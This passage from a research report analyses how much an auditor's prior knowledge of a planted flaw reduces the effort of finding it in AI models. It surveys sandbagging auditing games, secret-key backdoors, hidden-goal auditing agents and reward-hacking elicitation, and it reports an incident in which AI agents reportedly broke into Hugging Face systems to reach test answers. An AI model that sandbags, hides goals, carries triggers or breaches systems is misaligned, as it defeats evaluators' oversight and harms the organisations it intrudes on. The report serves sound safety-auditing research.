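Companies also have legitimate reasons to change their models, such as new data or a changing market. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) argues that manipulation-proof auditing leaves them too little freedom to do so. The audit may include enough questions to reconstruct the whole model, so a company that has to keep its model's answers the same can hardly change anything.

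In the proposed alternative, the company gives the auditor a random sample of cases with its current model's answers and discloses which class of models it may switch to. The auditor then looks for models in the new class that have the same gap as the current model. A weak audit has to find one such model, while a strong audit has to find them all. The auditor doesn't need to know what kind of model the company uses now.

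The number of cases a weak audit needs grows roughly in proportion to D/ε², where D measures how many different patterns of unequal treatment the new class can produce. Suppose a model can give any combination of yes-or-no answers for three people, two from one group and one from the other. The eight combinations produce only five different gaps, so the auditor has less to learn about the gap than about the model. D is never larger than the VC dimension, the usual measure of a class's flexibility. If the VC dimension is infinite, neither kind of audit is possible.

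Ajarra and Basu tested the method on two datasets by replacing a simple statistical model with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled cases, the estimated gap was off by 0.023 on one dataset and 0.008 on the other. But the guarantees depend on the company truthfully reporting its current model's answers and announcing its plans. The method therefore makes honest updates easier to approve but doesn't protect against the deception that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study.

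### Language models that underperform on purpose

These theorems concern classifiers, not language models that write long answers and use tools. The best evidence about language models comes from experiments. One concern is sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. A developer who relies on the result might release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether current methods can detect sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged on at least one test unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but some had harmless habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of similar size received the models and their test results, and had to identify which models were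 sandbagging and on which tests. It had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them.

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling every model clean. In the first phase, it put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three clean models, and was confident that one of the two sandbagging models was the only one fit for use. In the second phase, it recognised that model as a sandbagger and cleared one of the clean models, but it lowered its estimate for the other sandbagger from 93% to 49%, and so missed it.

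Black-box methods did worst. The team read transcripts and tried many prompts, hoping that a sandbagging model would make implausible mistakes or improve unusually much when prompted well. But clean models also made strange mistakes, and one of the sandbaggers improved less than some clean models did. Black-box methods had worked better in an earlier trial with simpler models, where the team caught one of two sandbaggers and falsely accused none of the three clean models.

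White-box methods were more promising. The team used probes, simple classifiers that detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, but they also reacted to harmless behavior in some models. The team did not trust the probes enough to rely on them, though doing so would have somewhat improved its predictions.

The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct answer to a question from the test it might be sandbagging on. This restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. For one of them, the blue team ran out of time to try it on the relevant test, and the researchers confirmed the effect only after the game. But the same kind of training also raised a clean model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Sandbagging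 was therefore easier to remove than to detect. Training on a different test helped only with the model that sandbagged on many tests.

Outside auditors may not be able to use these methods. The British government's AI Security Institute ran the project, and its summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, says that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

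An informed auditor would have needed far less work. The rules required each sandbagging model to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its trigger than without it, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. Someone who knew the trigger could therefore show the sandbagging with about 200 answers, 100 with the trigger and 100 without. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on the five models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Answers and person-hours are different units, and one search failed, so these figures do not give a competitive ratio.

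Like other models given a flaw before an auditing game, these sandbagging models are oblivious adversaries. They have no memory of earlier conversations, so they can't react to what the auditor asked in them. An agent that keeps notes between tasks could react, which would make it an adaptive adversary.

The game had only one blue team and ten models, including those in the trial, so it can't show how often each method would succeed in general. Taylor and colleagues also point out that the red team trained the models directly to underperform, which may make the sandbagging harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident.

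### Backdoors with a secret key

Cryptography can hide a planted flaw from a blind auditor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that can't be found in feasible time by querying the model without a secret key. An informed auditor who holds the key can demonstrate the backdoor with a few queries, so the competitive ratio has no useful upper bound.

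Flaws that arise by accident in training, unlike those a cryptographer plants, need not depend on a key. For example, Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model might come to sandbag because its developers tried to remove a dangerous ability and only hid it. If a model reasons in writing about when to underperform, an auditor may also be able to read that reasoning. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that models that sandbag to pursue their own goals could be harder to expose than the ones in their game, because such models might resist attempts to bring out their abilities.

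The cryptographic result therefore matters for an audit depending on whether the auditor trusts the developer. If the developer is honest, the auditor can leave backdoors with secret keys out of the set of possible flaws, and the ratio may be finite. If the developer might have planted such a backdoor, no feasible number of questions can show that the model is clean.

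## How can the ratio be measured in an experiment?

In an auditing game, a blind auditor looks for a planted flaw, which gives a laboratory half of what it needs to measure the ratio. The idea comes from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI, and *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) gave an early account of it. One researcher alters a neural network, for instance so that it labels any image containing both a cat and a dog as a rifle. Another then has to work out the change from the network alone.

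Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who posts as evhub, expanded the idea into a proposal for language models in 2021. In his game, an attacker alters a model so that it breaks a written specification. An auditor, who can see the model's internals but not its training data, describes what is wrong. A judge who knows everything then scores the description. If the attacker gave the model a political bias and the auditor reports only that it talks about politics too much, the score is medium-low. The game measures how much of the flaw the auditor describes, but it has no informed auditor and doesn't compare the resources used.

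### The same audit with and without the answer

A laboratory could extend the game with 12 flawed models, 12 clean models and three groups of runs, called arms. In the blind arm, the auditor learns only what the model is for. In the partly informed arm, the auditor also learns the kind of flaw to look for, such as a political bias. In the informed arm, the auditor learns the exact flaw and anything that triggers it. For clean models, auditors in the last two arms get a description of a flaw that the model doesn't have, so getting a description doesn't prove that the flaw exists. With 16 runs per model in each arm, the experiment has 24 × 3 × 16 = 1,152 runs.

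The arms must share the same models, tools, budget and grader, or the ratio will include effects other than knowledge. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) compares a team of AI agents that doesn't know a software vulnerability with a single agent that does, so the two differ in design as well as knowledge. The paper also includes results for the single agent without the vulnerability description, which gives a matched pair. Taking the two arms from different publications can also introduce differences other than knowledge. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists several teams' results on one hacking benchmark, but presents them as a record of progress rather than a controlled ranking because the teams used different settings.

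A person who has learned the flaw can't audit the same model blind afterwards, so the laboratory must randomly assign each human auditor to one arm. An AI auditor can start every run afresh, but its training data may describe the flaw. Prasanna and colleagues avoided this by choosing an auditor whose training data ended before *AuditBench* came out.

The partly informed arm splits the ratio into two factors. Suppose the blind auditor needs 140 queries, the partly informed auditor 28 and the informed auditor 4. The overall ratio of 35 is then a factor of 5 for not knowing the kind of flaw, multiplied by 7 for not knowing the rest. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the auditor of one model knows that it is hiding a secret word but not which word, so every run is partly informed. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of hacking agents, gives the place before the kind. Agents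 at the lowest level get only a website's address, the next level adds which pages are vulnerable, and the last adds the type of vulnerability. The two factors may depend on which hint comes first, so a laboratory that wants to separate the effects of kind and place needs a fourth arm, in which the auditor knows only the place.

The denominator should be the least effort needed to prove the flaw, but an informed auditor may still work wastefully. The laboratory should therefore let informed auditors try several approaches and use the one that takes the least effort on average. If nobody has tested informed auditors, the best known result can be used instead. *Greedy Restart Schedules* (2025) describes a measure of this kind that divides an optimisation program's running time by the best known time on the same problem. But the best known result also includes effort spent searching, so such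 a ratio understates how much effort is added by not knowing the flaw.

### What counts as a demonstration

In most auditing games, the auditor wins by describing the flaw correctly. Here, the informed auditor could win just by repeating the description it received, so both auditors should have to submit evidence that someone else can check. For example, they might submit a prompt that brings out the behaviour in at least 8 of 10 fresh replies from the audited model and in at most 1 of 10 from a clean one. Rarer flaws would need lower thresholds and more replies.

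*CyberGym* (2025) uses a similar rule to test whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. An input passes if it crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. Some wrong answers still pass, and *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examines inputs that did so by triggering a different flaw from the intended one. In *CVE-Bench* (2025), one agent did better when it was not given a description of the intended vulnerability, because it found easier ones.

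If an auditor finds a flaw other than the planted one, the laboratory should record it separately and let the run continue. The discovery is useful, but the effort spent on it doesn't belong in the ratio for the planted flaw. Hubinger suggested planting flaws larger than any the model already has, so that the auditor is less likely to stop at something else.

The grader has to know the planted flaw to recognise it, but shouldn't know which arm a submission came from. Each submission should also have a limited number of guesses. *AuditBench* lets its auditor submit ten guesses and counts a success if any of them is right. Its auditor doesn't have the list of 14 possible behaviours, but an auditor with the list could name ten at random and be right 71% of the time without testing the model. Taylor and colleagues had a referee rate how clearly the evidence supported each accusation, and the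 blue team needed a rating of at least 4 out of 7 to win.

### The evil-twin experiment

*Who's the Evil Twin?* measured how much hints help when the auditor has a clean model to compare with the altered one. In the first round, the models sorted small pictures into ten classes. The red team trained one model in each pair to label any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck. The trigger worked about 90% of the time, and on ordinary pictures the two models' accuracy differed by 0.4% on average. The blue team was not told which model in each pair was altered, so guessing would be right half the time.

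The red team prepared six hints. The weakest was only that someone had tampered with the training data. Hint 2 gave statistics about the colours in the training images. Hint 3 was that trucks made up about 28% of the altered training data instead of 10%, so the blue team concentrated on trucks. The strongest hint contained ten noisy examples of the trigger, but the blue team did not use it. The table shows how often each method picked the altered model.

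| Method | No hint | Hint 2 | Hint 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing images slightly to cause errors | 82% | 82% | 100% |
| Adding random noise to images | 58% | not tried | 54% |
| Finding the pixels that influence each answer | 73% | not tried | not tried |
| Comparing the models' internal features | 60% | not tried | not tried |
| Searching for changes that alter the output most | 43% | not tried | not tried |

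Hint 3 raised the success rate of one method by 18 percentage points but didn't help the other, random noise. If partly informed auditors were forced to use random noise, the hint would wrongly appear worthless, so auditors in every arm should be free to choose their methods. Some of the differences may also be luck. The 73% is 11 correct answers out of 15, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

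Later rounds used language models. When the red team hid private user data and instructions in one model's system message, the blue team extracted all the instructions without a hint. The red team altered another model to output claims that incurable diseases could be cured. After a hint to ask for stories about people with cancer, the blue team noticed that this model tended to write happy endings. The altered model in that round also contained extra components that its twin lacked, which revealed which of the two had been altered. In the last round, the red team removed information about Harry Potter from a model, and the blue team discovered what was missing only with a very strong hint.

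The study reports success rates but not the effort behind them, so it gives no competitive ratio. Picking the altered model is also easier than demonstrating its flaw. The best method in the first round never reconstructed the triangle, so it would fail the standard of evidence described above. The auditor also gets a large hint from knowing that exactly one of the two models is altered. Even with a clean model for comparison, finding the flaw can be hard. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two language models give to possible next words. In a single pass, with no information about what to look for, it found words related to about a third of the biases that researchers had planted.

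### Counting the cost

Queries are the simplest unit. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar count to compare optimisation programs, because computing time depends on the programming language, the coding style and the machine. But a count of queries leaves out the work of choosing them. Suppose a blind audit takes 140 queries and 5 hours of a person's time, while an informed one takes 4 queries and 1 hour. The ratio is 35 in queries but about 5 in money, if a query costs 1 cent and an hour costs $100. The laboratory should record queries, tokens, human hours and money, and choose the main unit before the experiment starts.

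A budget can also leave out some of the computation an auditor uses. *AuditBench* stops its auditor after 25,000 tokens of the auditor's own output, but doesn't count what the tools produce. Some of these tools use a second model to write many prompts and then run them all. Two auditors can therefore stay within the same limit while using very different amounts of computation.

The experiment also needs a rule for whether the grader's replies count toward the query totals. If checking each demonstration takes 20 replies and they count in both arms, 140 queries against 4 become 160 against 24, and the ratio falls from 35 to 6.7. The examples below do not count these replies in either arm.

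The time a blind search takes includes the time spent building tools before the trial. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, the clock started when the blue team received the models, so time spent preparing and testing methods beforehand didn't count. Suppose a tool takes 400 hours to build and shortens each blind audit from 20 hours to 10, while an informed auditor needs 1 hour and no tool. If the building time is left out, the tool lowers the ratio from 20 to 10. If it is spread over 10 audits, it adds 40 hours to each, and the ratio is 50. Over 100 audits, the ratio is 14. The tool saves time overall only after more than 40 audits.

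Tools can also leak the answer, because a tool tuned on a flaw may carry hints about it. *AuditBench* tuned its tools on 12 models that covered 6 of the 14 behaviours, and its results include all 14. A strict blind arm should use only flaws that the toolmakers have never seen.

### Runs that never finish

Blind runs often fail, and leaving out the failures makes the blind auditor look much better than it is. Suppose the laboratory stops any run that hasn't succeeded after 100 queries. Of 16 blind runs, 8 succeed after 40 queries on average and 8 fail. The informed auditor needs 4 queries. Counting only the successes gives a ratio of 40/4 = 10, even though the failed runs used 800 of the 1,120 blind queries.

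Hansen and colleagues divide the queries from all runs by the number of successes. Here that gives

$$\frac{8 \times 40 + 8 \times 100}{8} = 140$$

queries per success, and a ratio of 35. This is the expected cost for an auditor who gives up after 100 queries and starts again until a run succeeds. If half of all runs succeed, there is one failure on average before the first success, which adds 100 queries to the 40.

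Some auditors would carry on instead of starting again. Researchers who test fuzzers, programs that look for software bugs by trying huge numbers of inputs, analyze unfinished searches with the same statistical methods that medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. *Magma* (2020) repeats each search ten times and estimates the chance that a bug is still undiscovered at each moment. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) reports the average time a bug stays undiscovered, counting a failed search as lasting until the time limit. In the example, this average is (320 + 800)/16 = 70 queries. Dividing by 4 gives 17.5, which is a lower limit on the ratio because half the searches would have gone on longer.

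| Treatment of failed runs | Blind auditor's queries | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 40 | 10 |
| Count them up to the limit | More than 70 | More than 17.5 |
| Charge them and start again | 140 | 35 |

The result also depends on where the laboratory sets the query limit. If every successful run had finished within 60 queries, a limit of 60 would have given 100 queries per success and a ratio of 25. If the limit had been 200 and no more runs had succeeded, the ratio would have been 60. Hansen and colleagues warn that this measure is likely to be too pessimistic when the experimenter imposes a limit and fewer than half the runs succeed. The fairest limit is the number of queries at which the auditor would really give up, fixed before the results are in.

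If all 16 runs fail, the formula divides by zero. *SQG-Differential Evolution for difficult optimization problems under a tight function evaluation budget* (2017) recommends reporting that the expected number of queries per success exceeds the total used, which would be 1,600 here. That claim is too strong, because an auditor who succeeds in one run out of ten, and needs no more than 1,000 queries per success on average, would fail 16 times in a row about 19% of the time. Sixteen failures show, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 17%. The expected number of queries per success is then at least about 490, and the ratio is at least about 120.

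A laboratory should repeat any run that fails because of a technical fault, rather than count it as a failed search, and report how many such runs there were. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which covers 400 runs, the software did not try again when Claude's servers were overloaded, so Claude's completion rate came out lower than it should have.

### False alarms

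An auditor can use fewer queries by reporting flaws on weak evidence. Suppose one auditor reports a flaw after the first odd reply. It needs 20 queries on flawed models, but also reports flaws in half of the clean ones. A more careful auditor repeats each test, needs 60 queries and reports a flaw in 1 clean model in 20. If the informed auditor needs 4 queries, the ratios are 5 and 15, and the careless auditor looks three times better. The laboratory should therefore set a maximum false-alarm rate and compare only auditors that stay below it.

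False alarms are more common for some flaws than for others. Prasanna and colleagues repeated their whole procedure with a model that had no planted flaw and looked for confessions to each of the 14 behaviours. The confession rate was at most 1.5% for 12 of them, but 16.5% for the other two, seeking an emotional bond with users and self-promotion. When pressed to name a hidden goal, the model often invented one about keeping users engaged or promoting its developer. Reports of either flaw should therefore require stronger evidence.

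Clean models should also go through extra training, but of a harmless kind, because real models usually differ in harmless ways. Taylor and colleagues' red team did this by giving clean models habits such as overusing double negatives. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested a model-comparison tool on two identical copies of a model and found no false signals, but identical copies are the easiest control. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a model with a version trained to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods it tried missed the assumption and reported that the altered model's answers were shorter and less detailed. These differences were real, but they were side effects of the extra training.

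Testing an auditor on 12 clean models can reveal a high false-alarm rate, but 12 is too few to confirm a low one. If the auditor accuses none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 clean models with no false alarms.

### Few runs and a dozen flaws

Sixteen runs give only a rough estimate of the ratio. If 8 of them succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, the ratio could then be anywhere from about 18 to 86. With 80 successes in 160 runs, the ratio's range narrows to about 28 to 45. Small samples also make it hard to compare auditors. Hansen and colleagues note that even 4 successes out of 15 are not significantly different from none.

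Each flaw needs repeated runs, even when the experiment covers many flaws. *Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems* (2017) criticises pooling runs on different problems and recommends at least five to ten runs on each one. Suppose an auditor always finds one flaw in 10 queries and never finds another within 100 queries. Pooling eight runs on each gives an average of 110 queries per success, which is far too high for the first flaw and may be far too low for the second.

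The competitive ratio is a maximum over all the flaws considered, but an experiment can test only flaws that someone planted. If the laboratory drew its 12 flaws at random from some larger collection, the next flaw from that collection has a 1 in 13 chance of being harder than all of them. At 95% confidence, up to 22% of the collection could be harder than all 12. Accidental flaws may not resemble that collection at all. *AuditBench* warns that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training. The measured maximum can also be too high, because chance probably inflates the highest of 12 noisy estimates. The laboratory should repeat the test on that flaw before reporting its ratio.

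### Averages that disagree

A laboratory that audits for several flaws can report the largest ratio, the average of the ratios, or the ratio of the averages, which is the total number of blind queries divided by the total number of informed queries. The choice of measure can change which strategy scores best. Suppose an informed auditor needs 1 query to demonstrate an easy flaw and 100 to demonstrate a hard one. The table shows how many queries three blind strategies need.

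| Strategy | Queries, easy flaw | Queries, hard flaw | Average ratio | Ratio of averages | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 200 | 16 | **2.3** | 30 |
| B | 5 | 800 | **6.5** | 8.0 | 8 |
| C | 7 | 700 | 7 | 7 | **7** |

Strategy A has the best ratio of averages because it takes relatively little effort on the hard flaw, which accounts for most of the total. B has the best average ratio and C the best maximum. *Greedy Restart Schedules* notes that simple averages of effort favour performance on the problems that take the most effort, and describes averaging the logarithms as one alternative. For audits, this is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 7.7 for A, 6.3 for B and 7 for C. The geometric mean reduces the influence of an extremely high ratio on one flaw.

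A team that runs many audits and expects flaws like these in equal numbers should use the ratio of averages, because the averages determine its total number of queries. A regulator who wants a guarantee for every flaw in the set should use the maximum ratio. With either measure, the laboratory should average the runs for each flaw before dividing. Suppose two informed runs take 2 and 6 queries and the blind auditor always takes 40. Dividing run by run gives ratios of 20 and 6.7, which average 13.3. Dividing the averages gives 10, and over many runs the blind auditor does use 10 times as many queries.

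## What do red-teaming experiments show about the cost of not knowing?

Anthropic has built three AI agents that audit other models and start with different amounts of information. Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, tested all three on models with planted flaws. Dividing one result by the other doesn't give a competitive ratio, although the results look like its numerator and denominator.

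A researcher gives the evaluation agent a behaviour to look for, such as flattery, and the agent designs, codes and runs a test of how often a model shows it. In 88% of runs, the test could distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it.

The investigator has to uncover a goal that researchers trained a model to keep secret. It talks to the model, searches the model's training data and uses tools that read the model's internal workings. It succeeded in 13% of runs, and often fixated on its early ideas. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

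The breadth-first red-teaming agent isn't told the flaw either. It holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel and looks for anything worrying. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person has to read the many suspicious transcripts it produces, and that time should count towards the blind auditor's effort.

If every run has the same independent chance p of success, an auditor needs an average of 1/p runs to succeed once. That is 1/0.13 = 7.7 runs for the investigator and 1/0.88 = 1.1 for the evaluation agent, so the investigator needs 6.8 times as many (calculated before rounding). Anthropic doesn't report this ratio, which is calculated here.

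The figure of 6.8 isn't a competitive ratio, because the evaluation agent built a test for a behaviour that someone had described, while the investigator had to discover a secret goal. They also worked on different models, and their runs may differ in cost. If an investigator's run cost five times as much as an evaluation agent's, the same success rates would give a figure of 34. To get a proper denominator, Anthropic would have to tell the investigator the secret goal and record what it spends demonstrating that goal in the same model.

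The 88% is also an average over behaviours. Anthropic reports that the evaluation agent failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours, so it would need more than 1.1 runs for each of those.

### Finding the answer and recognising it

Counting 1/p runs assumes that the auditor can tell when a run has succeeded. The grader in an auditing game can tell because they know the answer, but a real auditor with eight reports, seven of them wrong, may not know which one to believe.

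The pooled investigators can help to separate the two problems. If k investigators work independently, the chance that at least one finds the secret goal is

$$1 - 0.87^k$$

The chance that at least one investigator finds the goal is 43% for four investigators and 75% for ten. In its summary, Anthropic says only that it used "many" agents. If each pool had four, the 42% success rate means that almost every right answer was recognised. If each had ten, the final answer was right in only about 56% of the pools where some investigator had found the goal. The calculation assumes that pooling only chooses among finished answers, but it may also combine partial clues from several runs, which would make recognition look better than it was.

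Pooling can help by reducing false alarms. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), agents inspect training data and question a model to judge whether someone has trained it to be harmful. With no false alarms allowed, a single agent detected 5.6% of the harmful models and a pool of agents detected 49.4%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a single agent detected 40.4% and a pool 55.8%. Single agents therefore picked up signs of many of the harmful models, but their scores were too noisy to separate these from the clean ones without false alarms.

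More searching doesn't help find flaws that every searcher misses. In *Efficient Multimodal Agents for Auditing 3D Worlds* (2026), small AI agents explore simulated worlds to look for anomalies, and a stronger model reviews what they recorded. The system succeeded on 35.8% of tasks with one explorer and 55.9% with six. If each explorer had an independent 35.8% chance on every task, six would have succeeded on 93%. Either the explorers kept missing the same anomalies or the reviewer failed to recognise some that they had recorded. Even so, six explorers and a reviewer did about as well as the stronger model exploring alone, and cost $0.69 per task instead of $3.22.

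### A broad tool and a narrow one

Two public tools show the difference between searching widely and testing one suspicion thoroughly. Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, uses one AI model to audit another. The auditor starts from a short seed instruction about what to try, then invents a situation, plays the user and simulates any tools. A third model scores the transcript. The first release included results for 14 models and 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the situations more realistic, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops the tool, and its version, *Inspect Petri*, includes over 170 seeds.

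A Petri auditor is partly informed, since each seed gives it an idea of what might be wrong. Using many seeds broadens the range of flaws the audit can look for. If none of the seeds points towards a flaw, the auditor may miss it however many conversations it holds.

Bloom instead starts with one behaviour that a researcher describes. It writes many scenarios that might bring the behaviour out, runs them and measures how often it appears. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on ten models whose instructions gave each an odd behaviour. For each behaviour, Bloom held 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with an unaltered one. It could tell the two models apart in nine of the ten cases.

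Bloom did no better when it also received example transcripts of the behaviour, so a description was enough. It failed only on self-promotion, which the unaltered model showed about as often as the altered one. More conversations wouldn't help, because there was hardly any difference to detect. Prasanna and colleagues had similar trouble with self-promotion, as their clean model often confessed to it.

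Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure how common it is. Anthropic reports in *Donating open source Petri* that it has since built Bloom into Petri.

### Hints about how to provoke a flaw

An auditor who knows the behaviour still has to work out how to provoke it. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) gave Petri auditors extra material to help with this. Every auditor had a description of the behaviour. Some also received a real codebase to draw on, and others received a summary of a related test and records of how the audited model had behaved on it. Judges then scored how strongly the behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10.

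The material made a large difference for reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. With the records, the average score rose in all four pairings of auditor and audited model, from 1.7 to 6.1 in one and from 4.8 to 9.1 in another. Most of this gain remained when the auditors received only the test's summary and no records. The summary briefly described how other researchers had provoked the behaviour and gave no evidence about the model itself.

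The codebase had the opposite effect, lowering the score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have restricted the auditor's imagination, or that models cheat less in realistic settings. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on two other behaviours, and the records didn't help when the auditors received differently worded instructions about reward hacking. The scores measure how strongly a behaviour appeared, not how much effort it took to find, so they can't be converted into a ratio of effort.

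*ANCHOR* (2026) reports success rates and turn counts for an auditor that tries to get a coding agent to complete harmful tasks and knows each task in advance. With a list of persuasion strategies, the auditor succeeded in 10 of 10 cases, in 8.3 turns on average. Without the list, it succeeded in 2 of 10, in 8.8 turns on average. These averages are close, but they leave out the extra attempts needed without the list. At a 20% success rate, the auditor needs an average of five attempts per success. If failed attempts also take 8.8 turns, each success takes 44 turns without the list, 5.3 times as many as with it. This ratio is calculated here from only ten cases, and it would be higher if failed attempts took longer.

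Even an auditor who knows the flaw may need many attempts to reproduce it. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and reached the answers to a test. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, divided the incident into four behaviours and rebuilt the conditions for each. They write that they "succeeded only because we knew what we were looking for", and that it still took a great deal of work. In their reconstruction of the first step, the model GLM 5.2 left test files in shared storage in 7 of 64 runs. At that rate, an auditor who already had the reconstruction would need about nine runs on average to see the behaviour once.

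Slocum and colleagues also built automated auditors on top of Petri and gave them only a general description of each behaviour. The auditors reproduced all four behaviours, but one of them, asking other agents for help, took most of the computation. At first the auditors worked independently. In a second version they worked in waves, and another agent reviewed the earlier attempts and proposed new ideas before each wave. This cut the computation needed for an 80% chance of producing the hardest behaviour by a factor of 2.2.

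Both versions had the same description, so the reduction in computation came from a better search. To reach an 80% chance of success, the independent auditors needed at least 2.2 times as much computation as the best auditor with that description. The experiment also shows that failed attempts on a language model can contain clues, unlike the empty areas in the simplest search problem.

### What hints were worth in an audit of software

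The most direct measurement of how much hints help comes from a study of software. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings*, Momeu and Sen (2026) had AI agents audit git2, a library that lets programs written in the language Rust use code written in C. Rust's compiler normally prevents memory errors, but it can't check the C code, so mistakes in the code connecting Rust and C can reintroduce them.

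Momeu and Sen kept the code and tools the same and varied the guidance. The guidance could include a list of objectives, which limited the audit to three kinds of defect, or a list of nine hazards that lead to memory errors. It could also include rules about evidence or a target of 25 well-supported findings. The agents could read public bug reports, so the table counts only defects that were not public. The last column is this report's own calculation.

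| Model and added guidance | New defects in each of three audits | Distinct new defects in all three | Average cost of an audit | Cost per distinct defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, none | 15, 19, 28 | 32 | $9.46 | $0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, all four | 12, 18, 16 | 26 | $10.20 | $1.18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, none | 18, 0, 14 | 23 | $0.93 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek, objectives | 7, 1, 5 | 7 | $0.47 | $0.20 |
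| DeepSeek, hazards | 17, 17, 15 | 26 | $1.44 | $0.17 |
| DeepSeek, evidence rules | 2, 7, 9 | 14 | $0.52 | $0.11 |
| DeepSeek, target | 30, 30, 22 | 38 | $3.02 | $0.24 |
| DeepSeek, all four | 14, 20, 18 | 25 | $2.87 | $0.34 |

The target helped DeepSeek most, although it contains no information about the defects. Without it, DeepSeek often stopped after spending a small part of its $10 budget. Part of the apparent effect of not knowing the defects may therefore come from stopping too soon. The target didn't lead the agents to invent defects. In a second library with few defects left to find, six audits with the same target reported only one or two findings each, and an AI judge rated none of the findings false.

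The list of hazards comes closest to telling an auditor what kind of flaw to look for. It made the three audits more alike but hardly raised the best result. The models probably knew these hazards already. The list of objectives seems to have made the results worse by narrowing the search.

Naming a kind of defect mattered most when the agents would otherwise have ignored it. No unguided audit reported unnecessary unsafe code, meaning code that switches off Rust's checks without needing to. When Momeu and Sen asked for it by name, one Claude audit produced 28 findings for $13.48. Unnecessary unsafe code is a risk and not yet a bug, so the unguided agents may not have considered it a defect. By naming it, Momeu and Sen told Claude what the client wanted as well as what to look for.

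The best guidance also depends on the standard of proof. Only 35% of DeepSeek's findings met Momeu and Sen's rules when it was given the target alone, compared with 74% when it was given all four kinds of guidance. The rules require, among other things, a single cause and stored output from a test. Each finding that met them, including defects that were already public, cost about $0.14 with the target alone and about $0.09 with full guidance. Full guidance is therefore cheaper for a client who needs proof, even though DeepSeek found more with the target alone.

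These results show how much hints help, but they don't give a competitive ratio, because no agent received a specific defect to demonstrate. With only three audits for each kind of guidance, and only one library, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### What another audit adds

Repeated audits of git2 found different defects. The 24 audits found 51 distinct new defects, 15 of which turned up in only one audit. With the target, one DeepSeek audit found 27.3 new defects on average, two together found an average of 34.7, and all three found 38. The first audit therefore cost about $0.11 per new defect, the second $0.41 for each defect it added, and the third $0.91. These figures are calculated from Momeu and Sen's counts.

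Momeu and Sen suggest, but did not test, that money is better spent repeating an audit than lengthening it. Their figures partly support this. Three short DeepSeek audits without guidance cost $2.79 and found 23 distinct defects, while one longer DeepSeek audit with the target cost $3.02 and found an average of 27.3. But three DeepSeek audits with the target cost $9.06 and found 38, while a single unguided audit by Claude cost $9.46 and found an average of 20.7. In these comparisons, the money was better spent first on making a cheap auditor persist, and then on repeating the audit.

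Using different models can also reduce the overlap. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for bugs in 20,375 programs that a programming contest site had accepted as correct. Five coding agents, running on four models, each found between 514 and 597 faulty programs. Together they found 906, about 60% more than the average agent.

The agents never saw the programs they were testing. For each contest problem, an agent read the problem and one correct solution, then wrote up to 50 test inputs. An auditor who knew a program's bug could demonstrate it with one input, so for each bug an agent caught, it ran at most 50 times as many tests as that auditor would. This limit, calculated here, excludes bugs that the tests missed and the work of writing the tests, though each problem's tests were used on about 190 programs.

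Many of the bugs in such programs are easy to find without knowing about them in advance. In programs the site had rejected, 50 random inputs caught about 83% of the bugs and the agents' inputs caught 92% to 93%. On another set of faulty programs, random inputs did better at first, but later each extra input from an agent added nearly six times as much coverage as a random one. This pattern fits Böhme and Paul's advice to start with random tests and then switch to systematic ones.

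### Dividing a budget

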